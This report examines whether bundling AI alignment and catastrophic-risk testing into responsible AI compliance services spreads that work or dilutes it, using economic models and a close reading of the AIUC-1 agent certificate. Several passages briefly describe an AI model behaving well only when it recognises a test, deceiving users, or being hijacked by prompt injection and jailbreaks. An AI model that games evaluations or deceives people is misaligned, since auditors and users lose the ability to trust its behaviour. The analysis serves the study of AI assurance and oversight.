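# Selling AI alignment inside responsible AI compliance services: does it spread the work or dilute it?

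## What is being sold, who buys it, and three predictions about the effect

Responsible AI services are paid advice, software, audits and certificates that address the fairness, privacy, security, transparency and legal compliance of AI systems. A bank might buy them to check that a lending model treats applicants equally, or a hospital to show that a diagnostic tool handles patient records lawfully. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that vendors appeared as early as 2010. The rush of new companies, however, is recent.

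AI alignment developed separately. It is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is highly capable and nobody is watching it closely. Alignment is part of the wider field of catastrophic-risk work, which involves testing for and reducing very large harms from AI, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

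Some sellers now bundle alignment work with responsible AI compliance in a single product, standard or certificate. The AIUC-1 certificate, for example, covers privacy, security and catastrophic misuse. A bundle could bring alignment work to companies that would never have bought it alone. It could also take money and attention away from harder alignment research, or reduce that research to filling in a form.

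### What each kind of seller delivers

IAPP sorts the vendors into four categories. Policy and compliance vendors help a company write its AI rules, set up review boards and keep its documents in line with regulation. Technical assessment and evaluation vendors measure properties such as data quality, robustness, safety and fairness. Assurance and auditing vendors carry out independent checks against policies, standards or laws. Consulting and advisory vendors plan the programme and prepare the company to run it. Many firms work in several categories.

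The large accountancy firms are an example of the overlap. In July 2025 PwC UK (2025) launched a set of services called "Assurance for AI". A client can buy a formal independent opinion on its controls, the procedures and checks that surround an AI system. It can also buy advisory and testing work, in which PwC's staff measure how accurate, fair, explainable and robust the system is. But a client can get a favourable opinion on its controls even if nobody outside the company has tested the system. Deloitte (2026) expanded a similar line of services in August 2026, with governance frameworks, risk assessments, model validation and SOC reports (a standard type of accountant's report on a service provider's controls).

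Even these firms are unsure how much confidence they can supply. Kissin (2025), in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, described accountants who hoped to repeat the profits they had made from assurance of companies' environmental and social figures. Pragasen Morgan, who leads technology risk at EY in the UK, told the paper that no Big Four firm was yet ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models change over time and do not always react the same way to the same situation. Kissin added that some services sold as assurance are light-touch advice or a check against one piece of legislation.

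Governance platforms are software. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists what buyers should look for: an inventory of every AI system in the company, support for rules such as the EU's AI Act, tools that collect evidence for regulators, and automatic enforcement of company policy while the systems run. Holistic AI, a vendor, reports that Gartner scored 13 vendors in its first ranking of these platforms. Gartner also surveyed 360 organisations in 2025 and found that those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve highly effective AI governance. This is weak evidence that the software works, because companies that already take governance seriously are also the most likely to buy it.

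Audit and certification firms sell assessments of AI systems that people outside the client company can use. The British Standards Institution, for instance, examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets and checks whether the system works as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives this service as an example, but calls the quality of the goods and services on the wider market "currently unclear". It also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

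Insurers sell a promise to pay for losses in return for a premium. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) explain in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers can change behaviour by charging more for riskier systems, setting conditions for cover and excluding risks they cannot price. Cover is easiest to sell for everyday failures. Kissin found that some insurers cover losses from faulty tools such as customer-service chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that others refuse to cover any AI-related harms because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic.

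The last group is the specialist evaluators, a few small organisations that mainly test the most capable models for dangerous abilities or tendencies. One of them, METR, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Their customers are the developers, who receive findings about their own models, sometimes before release. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

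Across the audit trade, the company under assessment usually chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives, and they cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### How large the market is

Gartner put spending on AI governance at $492 million in 2026 and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2030. Gartner (2026) forecast in July that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. By these figures, governance spending is less than one cent for every dollar spent on models and platforms.

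In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the first official survey of a national AI assurance market. It counted 524 firms with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (the value of what they produced minus the cost of what they bought in) of £1.01 billion. That figure, for one country in 2024, is more than double what Gartner expected organisations to spend on AI governance in 2026. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that did the work in-house.

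Forecasts vary even more. DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market kept growing at its recent pace. The September 2025 roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion if barriers to wider AI use disappear. Tomei and colleagues cite a projection of $276 billion by 2030 for "AI de-risking", a label that could cover almost anything. None of these totals separates out catastrophic-risk work, so market growth doesn't measure growth in alignment work.

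The British figures have not been fully updated. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, announced a September 2026 meeting on the roadmap but still used the 2024 value. It also said the sector lacked an agreed competency framework and a professional body, among other things. Newer figures exist for the related AI security market, where the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* records a rise from 66 providers in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 study.

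### Audit, attestation, certification and accreditation

Sellers use these four words loosely, and buyers can easily confuse them. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, carried out by a qualified party to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, separate audit from assurance. They use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for one that also covers the process that produced them and continues throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. In its broad sense, which is more useful for a market this mixed, assurance is any evidence an assessor provides to justify other people's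 confidence in a system or an organisation.

The remaining words have fixed meanings in an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). Attestation means issuing a statement that something fulfils specified requirements, and a company can attest to its own product. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, defines certification as attestation by an independent third party about a product, a person or a management system. In accreditation, a body such as Britain's UKAS, which says its role is to "check the checkers", attests that a certifying firm is competent and impartial.

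Suppose a software company hires a firm to examine its AI controls. The examination is the audit, and the statement the firm issues at the end is the certificate. An accreditation body judges whether the firm is fit to issue it. Some firms issue certificates without accreditation, so two certificates with similar titles may have very different backing. In September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems.

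A certificate also covers only the "specified requirements". If the list has forty items about data handling and one about dangerous capabilities, a pass means that the company satisfied the wording of all forty-one, and the reader has to find out what the one about dangerous capabilities required. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's note that the statement does not by itself carry any contractual or legal guarantee.

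### Developers and deployers

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer uses or builds on a model that someone else trained. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages might rent access to a model from an AI company, write instructions for it, connect it to the bank's own documents and put it on the bank's website. The AI company is the developer because it chose the training data and methods, and it can change the model. The bank is the deployer, and it decides what the chatbot can access, who may use it, and when a member of staff takes over.

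The bank can act on most of what responsible AI services check. Its staff can test whether the chatbot misstates interest rates, gives worse answers to some groups of customers or reveals someone else's account details, and they can fix much of what they find. Alignment is harder for them to test and fix. For example, whether a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test depends largely on how the developer trained it, and the bank can neither see that training nor redo it. The bank can limit the damage, for instance by not letting the chatbot move money, and it can switch supplier. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers for this reason, and add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

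Most buyers of responsible AI services appear to be deployers, though no census confirms this. Deloitte aims its services at organisations adopting AI, and DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the key customers of specialised assurance firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

DSIT found that most customers seek assurance to protect their reputations. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 62% with bias audits, but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Red teaming is a basic technique of catastrophic-risk testing, so customers typically know least about the part of a bundle that matters most for alignment.

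A defender of bundles can reasonably argue that they could encourage alignment work through the supply chain, because deployers are the developers' customers and can make demands. A bank that needs evidence about its chatbot for a certificate may ask the AI company to supply it. If enough banks ask, the AI company has a commercial reason to run the tests, even though the banks do no alignment work themselves. This only works if the certificate requires evidence about the model and the developer can't satisfy all its customers with marketing material.

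### Three predictions

The optimistic prediction is that bundling widens adoption. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence each give companies a reason to reduce AI risk, because a risky company can face a higher premium, a bad finding, a lost contract or a lower valuation. They cite commercial property owners who replaced their roofs after insurers raised their premiums, and argue that the same incentives can unlock funding for safety research. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar from audits of frontier developers. With one credible assessment, customers don't each have to investigate a developer, and developers that pass have an advantage in competing for contracts. Both works defend market checks in general rather than bundles, but the argument extends easily to bundles. If investors, insurers and procurement teams already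 ask for AI assurance, as techUK reports, then companies that buy it will also get any alignment work included in the package.

The analogy is also weakest for the roof. A property owner bears much of the loss when a roof fails, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the company that caused it. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind DSIT's estimates, lists "positive externalities" among four barriers to the market's growth. The term means that part of the benefit of a check goes to people who did not pay for it, so companies buy too few checks. The shortfall is presumably largest for catastrophic risk. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

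A gloomier prediction is that easy checks will crowd out hard ones by taking money, effort or public support that catastrophic-risk work would otherwise have had. Brundage and colleagues come close to this view when they reject a single, undifferentiated audit. They argue that it would either "hollow out" audits where these most need to be strong or burden companies that need only a lighter check. Their own proposal covers harms from leaks of user data to biological weapons, but they object to applying the same level of scrutiny to everything. Crowding out could also happen through staffing. The UK roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to hire people who combine machine learning with law and governance, and the time engineers spend testing hiring software is unavailable for testing frontier models.

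Whether bias work takes resources from alignment depends largely on where those resources would have gone otherwise. A bank's compliance budget would not have paid for alignment research, so spending it on bias audits takes nothing away. An AI company's safety team, or a legislature with time for one AI bill, could have worked on alignment instead. Public spending on fairness need not displace spending on alignment either. DSIT awarded just over £500,000 for new ways to audit AI for bias in a competition that ended in March 2025, and that September it announced £11 million for ways to assure highly capable systems. One department's budget is a small sample, but funding work on fairness did not stop DSIT from funding work on highly capable systems.

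Checkbox compliance means meeting a written requirement without reducing the risk that prompted it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and point to financial auditing, where auditors can follow procedure and still miss systemic problems. The buyers' motives make this worry plausible. A company that wants to protect its reputation needs a certificate it can display, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they look for familiar brands and quality marks when deciding whether to trust a technology. If a mark earns trust however weak the assessment behind it, the cheapest assessment that provides the mark will attract customers. techUK insists that assurance "is not a compliance exercise" when firms do it well, but that claim doesn't establish how often they do.

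More than one of these predictions can be true, because they concern different people. Adoption concerns companies that used to do nothing, crowding out mainly concerns developers, researchers and lawmakers who could be doing something harder, and checkbox compliance concerns what happens inside each company that signs up. For example, a certificate might reach a thousand new deployers, become only paperwork at nine hundred, improve the other hundred, and make no difference to the laboratories that train the models.

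Three questions help to sort this out in any particular case. The first is who adopted the check. A long list of certified companies supports the optimistic prediction only if it includes companies that would otherwise have done less, and it bears on alignment mainly if developers are on the list or feel pressure from companies that are. The second is what the assessor tested, which may be a model's behaviour, a company's procedures or a folder of documents, and may or may not include the catastrophic-risk items. The third is what changed because of the check. This is the hardest to answer because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, so comparing certified with uncertified companies will make the certificate look more effective than it is. Crowding out is even harder to observe, because the evidence would be work that others did not do.

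## How a bundle changes what a company does: a worked model

A company that buys a bundle has to divide its staff's time between the parts. An assessor can easily check some of the work, such as whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men. Catastrophic-risk work is much harder to check, because success means that a rare event did not happen, and it probably would not have happened that year anyway. Economists use a standard model of this kind of choice to work out when rewarding the easily checked work reduces the hard-to-check work and when it increases it.

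Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the model with a dispute about schools. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised exams test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a reward for one task also changes how much attention the other tasks get. If two tasks compete for the same hours, the harder one is to measure, the weaker the reward for the other should be. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a flat fee. Completion dates are easy to check, but they argue that home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time because a builder chasing the bonus would take less care over the details.

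The same logic applies to safety. Holmström (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, cites BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry little risk, so staff under pressure may accept it. Holmström treats this as one likely cause of the spill among several.

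### The model in symbols

Let e1 be a company's effort on easily checked tasks and e2 its effort on catastrophic-risk work. Each unit of effort brings the company a benefit, b1 or b2, which might come from extra sales, a lower insurance premium or the company's own wish to avoid harm. The company chooses e1 and e2 to make this as large as possible:

b1·e1 + b2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2² + 2k·e1·e2)

The first two terms are the benefits, and the rest is the cost, which rises faster as effort grows. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how each task affects the cost of the other. It is positive when time spent on one task raises the cost of the other, as happens when the same few engineers do both. It is negative when work on one lowers the cost of the other, as when a list of every AI system in the company also shows which ones need testing for dangerous abilities. Holmstrom and Milgrom's full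 model adds measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk.

The company keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

b1 = e1 + k·e2

b2 = e2 + k·e1

The first equation gives e1 = b1 − k·e2. Putting that into the second gives b2 = e2 + k·b1 − k²·e2, and therefore:

e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

By the same steps, e1 = (b1 − k·b2) / (1 − k²). When k is positive, a larger b1 makes e2 smaller, so the company does less catastrophic-risk work even though the reward for it has not fallen.

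The numbers below are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured k or the benefits for a real company.

| Situation | k | b1 | b2 | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete, no certificate | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Certificate rewards only the easy tasks | 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 13.33 | 1.33 |
| Certificate also tests the hard part | 0.5 | 14 | 12 | 10.67 | 6.67 |
| Tasks help each other, no certificate | −0.5 | 10 | 8 | 18.67 | 17.33 |
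| Certificate rewards only the easy tasks | −0.5 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 20 |

When the tasks compete, a certificate that rewards only the easy ones cuts catastrophic-risk work by two-thirds. Total effort still rises, from 12 units to 14.67, so the company would appear to have improved if judged only by its overall spending on responsible AI. The certificate can avoid this cut without rewarding both parts equally. With k at 0.5, e2 stays the same if b2 rises by half as much as b1, so an increase of 2 in b2 would have offset the increase of 4 in b1.

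If nobody can measure catastrophic-risk work at all, it may be best not to reward everyday checking either. Suppose outsiders gain 10 from each unit of everyday checking, which an assessor can measure perfectly, and 20 from each unit of catastrophic-risk work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then sets the best extra reward for everyday checking at 10 − 0.5 × 20, which is zero. They also suggest a less drastic remedy, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could do this with a separate safety team whose staff and budget the compliance department cannot use.

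### More companies, less effort at each

The optimistic prediction is that a bundle will attract enough companies to increase the total work, even if each company does less. Suppose ten companies buy catastrophic-risk testing on its own and do 4 units of work each, for a total of 40. If a bundle then attracts a hundred companies, including the original ten, and each does 1.33 units, the total rises to 133. At that rate, any bundle with more than thirty buyers would exceed the original 40.

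But suppose the danger lies mainly with five frontier developers among the original ten. Their combined effort falls by two-thirds, from 20 units to 6.67, even though the total across all companies more than triples. The total of 133 is also a high estimate, because it assumes that all ninety newcomers gain as much from catastrophic-risk work as the original ten. At the certificate's b1 of 14, a company whose b2 is 7 or less does no catastrophic-risk work.

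Pressure from deployers could raise b2 for the five developers and reverse the loss, but it could also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with safety. In the paper's simplest example, final safety without regulation is 0.5, and each company contributes 0.25 if they split revenue equally. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will do all the work needed to meet the minimum. Final safety falls to 0.49. A lower minimum can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 brings it down to 0.38.

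A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this model, and floors for both companies can help. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles and both earn more, because each can rely on the other's contribution. A voluntary certificate works much like a legal floor if large customers insist on it. Backfiring also depends on the specialist being able to make up for what the developer leaves out. A bank can't do that for alignment, so if a certificate really tested the underlying model, the developer couldn't rely on anyone else to do the work.

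### Selling tests that few companies would buy alone

The economics of bundling explains how a seller might find the hundred buyers. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) studies buyers who value the parts of a package differently. *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?* (Kobayashi, 2005) reproduces one of Adams and Yellen's examples, with four buyers and two products. Suppose the products are catastrophic-risk tests, which cost the seller 30 per customer, and everyday checks, which cost 20.

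| Buyer | Most it would pay for catastrophic-risk tests | Most it would pay for everyday checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 60 |
| D | 10 | 90 |

If the seller offers the products separately, its most profitable prices are 90 for the tests and 60 for the checks. Only A buys the tests, only C and D buy the checks, and the seller makes a profit of 140. If it sells only a bundle, at 100, all four companies buy it, which raises the number of customers for the tests from one to four and the profit to 200.

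Buyer D receives tests that it values at 10 and that cost 30 to carry out. This is waste in Adams and Yellen's analysis, but it may not be here, because people outside the company also benefit from the tests.

The seller can raise profit further, to 230, by keeping the bundle at 100 and also offering each part alone at 90. But D, the company least interested in catastrophic risk, then buys only the everyday checks and skips the testing. Certificates can allow something similar through scope discretion, the assessed company's freedom to decide which systems and risks the assessment covers.

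The example works because the companies that care most about one part care least about the other. Kobayashi also describes the opposite case, in which the company willing to pay most for the tests is also willing to pay most for the checks, and so on down the list. Bundling then earns 130, against 140 for separate sales. If the seller saves 10 on each bundle, bundling earns 150 and becomes worthwhile again. Such savings are plausible, since an auditor who already has access to a company's staff and documents can add further tests more cheaply. Kobayashi thinks ordinary savings like these explain most bundles. He also warns that economists have mostly studied sellers with a monopoly and have rarely tested their models against data.

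### Cheapening the part nobody can judge

Buyer D barely values the catastrophic-risk tests and probably couldn't tell whether the seller had done them well. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after purchase, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* points out that a buyer learns how good a wine is by drinking it. After a car repair, though, the driver learns that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

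Dulleck and Kerschbamer identify two protections. Liability makes the seller answer for inadequate work, and verifiability lets the buyer confirm what the seller did, for instance by asking the mechanic for the old part. In their model, a seller subject to neither protection always supplies the cheap treatment. Buyers expect this and pay only what the cheap treatment is worth to them. If that doesn't cover the seller's costs, the market disappears, but if few buyers need the expensive treatment, the market can survive on cheap ones. A trade in superficial catastrophic-risk checks could therefore last for years, because most of its customers would never have needed a thorough one. A driver finds out about a bad repair when the car still won't start, whereas a company with a superficial test may get no warning before a disaster.

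Suppose the seller in the bundling example replaces its tests, which cost 30, with a questionnaire that costs 5. It can keep the 25 it saves, or cut its price and take customers from more careful rivals. It can't easily save money on the everyday checks, because a bank whose regulator asks for figures on bias will notice if they are missing. The seller therefore saves money on the part that buyers value and understand least.

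A certificate is supposed to solve this problem. *AI Certification* (2021) argues that an organised third party can collect evidence that individual buyers cannot, including evidence about what it calls "Potemkin" attributes, which nobody can identify without inside information. But buyers also have trouble judging the certifier's work, so the certificate is partly a credence good itself. Assessors could help by stating on the certificate how deeply they looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier audits. The lower two take less time and expertise. They can catch some errors and confirm that a company is making a serious effort to comply, but only the upper two address the possibility that the company is deliberately deceiving its auditor.

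Bundling can also have the opposite effect. In Dana and Spier's model in *Bundling and quality assurance* (2018), bundling two products can improve their quality if buyers discover that quality through use. Customers who have to buy both learn more about the seller and punish poor work more severely. Similarly, a certifier caught faking its catastrophic-risk tests might also lose its privacy and security business. That threat only works if somebody discovers the fakery. With credence goods, ordinary use wouldn't reveal it, so it would take something else, such as a whistleblower or an independent retest.

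The assessed company can also weaken the work. Holmström describes employees who raise their measured performance through activity that has no value. At Wells Fargo, some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A company seeking a certificate can do something similar, usually without breaking the law, by writing an incident plan that nobody intends to follow. This checkbox compliance can happen even when k is zero and the tasks do not compete.

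### Limits of the model

The most important unknown is k, which probably varies between companies. Two engineers at a small firm cannot test for bias and for dangerous abilities at the same time, whereas a large developer can hire more people. k may also change over time. A company that starts with everyday checks might build records and skills that make catastrophic-risk work cheaper later, but the model covers only a single decision.

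The model also gives every unit of effort equal weight, whether a bank or a developer does the work, and effort does not translate directly into a lower chance of catastrophe.

Finally, the model takes the benefits b1 and b2 as given, but real certificates may hardly affect them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but accepts that it may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough. It responds that buyers, regulators and investors must treat the certificate as relevant to their decisions. If they don't, b1 and b2 stay the same, and so does the company's effort.

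### What each prediction would look like in real data

If bundling widens adoption, many of the buyers will be companies that did no catastrophic-risk work before, and they will start running tests they had not planned. The best evidence would come from a sudden outside demand, such as a large customer starting to require the certificate. Researchers could then compare that customer's suppliers with similar companies that faced no such demand. They could also check whether developers publish more test results after deployers start asking for them.

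Crowding out would appear mainly inside the developers. After a company adopts the bundle, the staff time and computing power it devotes to catastrophic-risk testing would fall, or grow more slowly than at comparable companies, while its spending on everyday compliance rose. Total budgets would not reveal this, since they also rise in the model. Outside the company, specialist evaluators might lose contracts to firms that sell bundles. Timing matters because a company that was already cutting its safety team may buy a certificate to cover the gap.

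With checkbox compliance, almost everyone would pass, assessments would get shorter and cheaper, and certified companies would do no better than others in independent tests. Research on American nursing homes shows how to look for this. A government website rates the homes partly on quality measures they report themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two studies that found substantial underreporting on at least some of these measures. Researchers could compare AI companies' own reports with outside evidence in the same way. For privacy and security, they could use records of breaches. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so researchers would need repeat tests by an assessor with no stake in the first result.

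## AIUC-1: one certificate for privacy, security and catastrophic misuse

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or writing code without a person approving every step. A company that sells an agent can pay assessors to check it against the standard, and if the agent passes, the company gets a certificate to show its customers. Most of the standard concerns privacy, security and reliability, but two requirements concern very large harms, one covering cyberattacks and the other covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AIUC-1 is therefore a direct test of whether bundling catastrophic-risk work with other compliance work can bring it to companies that wanted a certificate for other reasons.

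### The company behind the standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the standard in 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, also invested. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. Rajiv Dattani, another founder, was chief operating officer of METR, the specialist evaluator. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

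These founders know what serious testing for catastrophic risk involves, but their links to Anthropic are also some reason for caution. *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), by the software vendor Aguardic, lists Anthropic among the standard's technical contributors, and the two requirements on catastrophic harm rely on test results from model developers such as Anthropic. This does not show that anyone shaped the requirements to favour a developer.

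AIUC says it aims to get businesses to use agents sooner. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman had spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance startup, because GitHub's customers were wary of its coding assistant and the legal risks over intellectual property. A certificate that removes such worries could make each agent safer but also lead businesses to use many more agents, so it could raise or lower total risk.

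### From scoping to insurance

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the steps a software company would go through to get the certificate for, say, an agent that answers shoppers' complaints and issues refunds. Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

The first step, scoping, settles which agent the certificate will cover. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then collect the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and look for gaps. They also help the company close them by updating policies or adding technical safeguards.

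Next, AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks and failures, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), data leaks, harmful answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to auditors, says certification involves thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.

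AIUC gave its own refund example in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The vendor provides the agent's transaction limits, a log of its actions and the settings that restrict which payment tools it can use. An assessor then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or decide matters outside its job. The final record covers what went wrong, what the vendor fixed and the result of the retest.

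An accredited auditor examines the rest of the evidence, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. After that, the audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The vendor can then buy insurance. In February 2026 AIUC issued ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, what it called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage, and traditional insurers back it.

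### What the Society domain requires

AIUC attached the full standard, as it stood on 15 July 2026, to its response. The standard has 51 requirements in six domains. Six of the requirements call for third-party testing at least every three months.

| Domain | Requirements | Typical subject | Quarterly third-party tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | One customer's data reaching another | 0 |
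| Security | 10 | Attempts to hijack the agent | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Offensive, biased or out-of-scope answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts and unauthorised actions | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Incident plans, logs and supplier checks | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | 0 |

Under each requirement, the standard lists controls a company "should" have and others it "may" have. In its refund example, AIUC describes one of the "may" controls, human approval of sensitive actions, as supplemental. Auditors therefore appear to look mainly for the "should" controls.

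The Society domain consists of F001, on cyber misuse, and F002, on catastrophic misuse. Under both, the company is to "implement or document guardrails". The only "should" item in F001 is the results of the model developer's own tests of offensive cyber capabilities and of the measures that limit them. The only one in F002 is the developer's results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Blocking requests for help with a cyberattack and watching for signs that a user is developing a weapon are only "may" items.

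A company can therefore meet both requirements with documents alone, even documents written by another company. The refund company could submit a report by the developer of the model it rents, without running a test or building a filter itself. The wording also sets no minimum score for the developer's results. Readers of secondary accounts could easily miss that documents are enough. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* keeps the "or", but LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* describes guardrails that a company has "implemented and documented", which is stricter than the standard.

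Under requirement A008, in the privacy domain, a company should build safeguards against leaks of passwords and other credentials. It should scan what users type for them, keep them out of the code its agent writes and store them securely. For the risk that its agent helps someone with a biological weapon, by contrast, the company should obtain a report.

A good defence of this arrangement is that testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and dangerous knowledge, and a company that sells refund software has neither. The developer can run the test once for everyone who uses the model. If hundreds of vendors repeated it, they would waste money and might spread the knowledge.

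But the developer's tests cover its model, not the agent the customer is buying. In its response, AIUC itself argues that reports on a model can inform a buyer but do not show that a particular use of the model is properly configured and controlled. After the developer's tests, a vendor might retrain the model on its own data, switch off a filter or connect the model to software that orders laboratory supplies, and the core evidence for F002 could stay the same.

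Other requirements fill part of the gap. The security domain includes automatic filtering of users' requests, which might stop some dangerous ones, and its testers attempt jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Under C012, outside experts test every quarter for any further risks the vendor has put on its own list, which could include biological weapons. But the vendor chooses what to list, and a refund company has little reason to add biological weapons.

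Vendors can also buy a ready-made filter template, *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, which its seller, Aguardic, says detects instructions for making weapons and blocks help with planning attacks. A company that installs it does more than the core of F001 and F002 requires, but neither requirement obliges anyone to check that the filter works.

Secondary accounts also disagree about the Safety domain. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in both Safety and Society. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, lists Safety among three domains that need adversarial testing as well as documents. The July text supports Mindgard on the domain as a whole, because C010, C011 and C012 all call for outside tests every quarter. Zeltser's warning still holds for individual Safety requirements, such as C001's list of risks, and for Society, which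 is not one of Mindgard's three domains.

The standard has gained two requirements since January, when the version LatticeFlow summarises had 49. The additions concern leaked credentials and insecure code. Customers probably meet those problems often, so the additions are sensible, but they also fit the economic prediction that a seller will improve the parts of a bundle that buyers can judge.

### Does the certificate put pressure on developers?

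F001 and F002 could still create the supply-chain pressure that defenders of bundles hope for, because they send deployers to developers for evidence about the underlying model. For the leading models, however, that evidence is often already public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes the reports that developers publish with new models, which cover risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, and recommends more openness where reporting is limited. A vendor that rents a well-documented model can probably download what it needs, and the developer may never learn that anyone used the report for a certificate.

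The requirement would matter more for a model whose developer has published no such tests. The vendor would have to press the developer for results or choose another model. AIUC could increase the pressure by specifying what a usable report must contain, such as how the developer ran each test and whether an outsider checked it.

### Misuse, error and a model's own goals

None of AIUC-1's 51 requirements calls for testing whether a capable system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Alignment concerns this possibility as well as misuse, where a person wants to do harm, and error, where a system fails at its task.

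The closest AIUC-1 comes to alignment is the mention of deception in C003 and C010, which list it as a harmful output alongside angry responses, offensive content and bias. A tester working from that list might catch an agent that lies to a shopper about the refund policy, but would probably miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Supplier checks under E006 apply to the companies that provide the underlying model, but they cover data handling, security and legal compliance.

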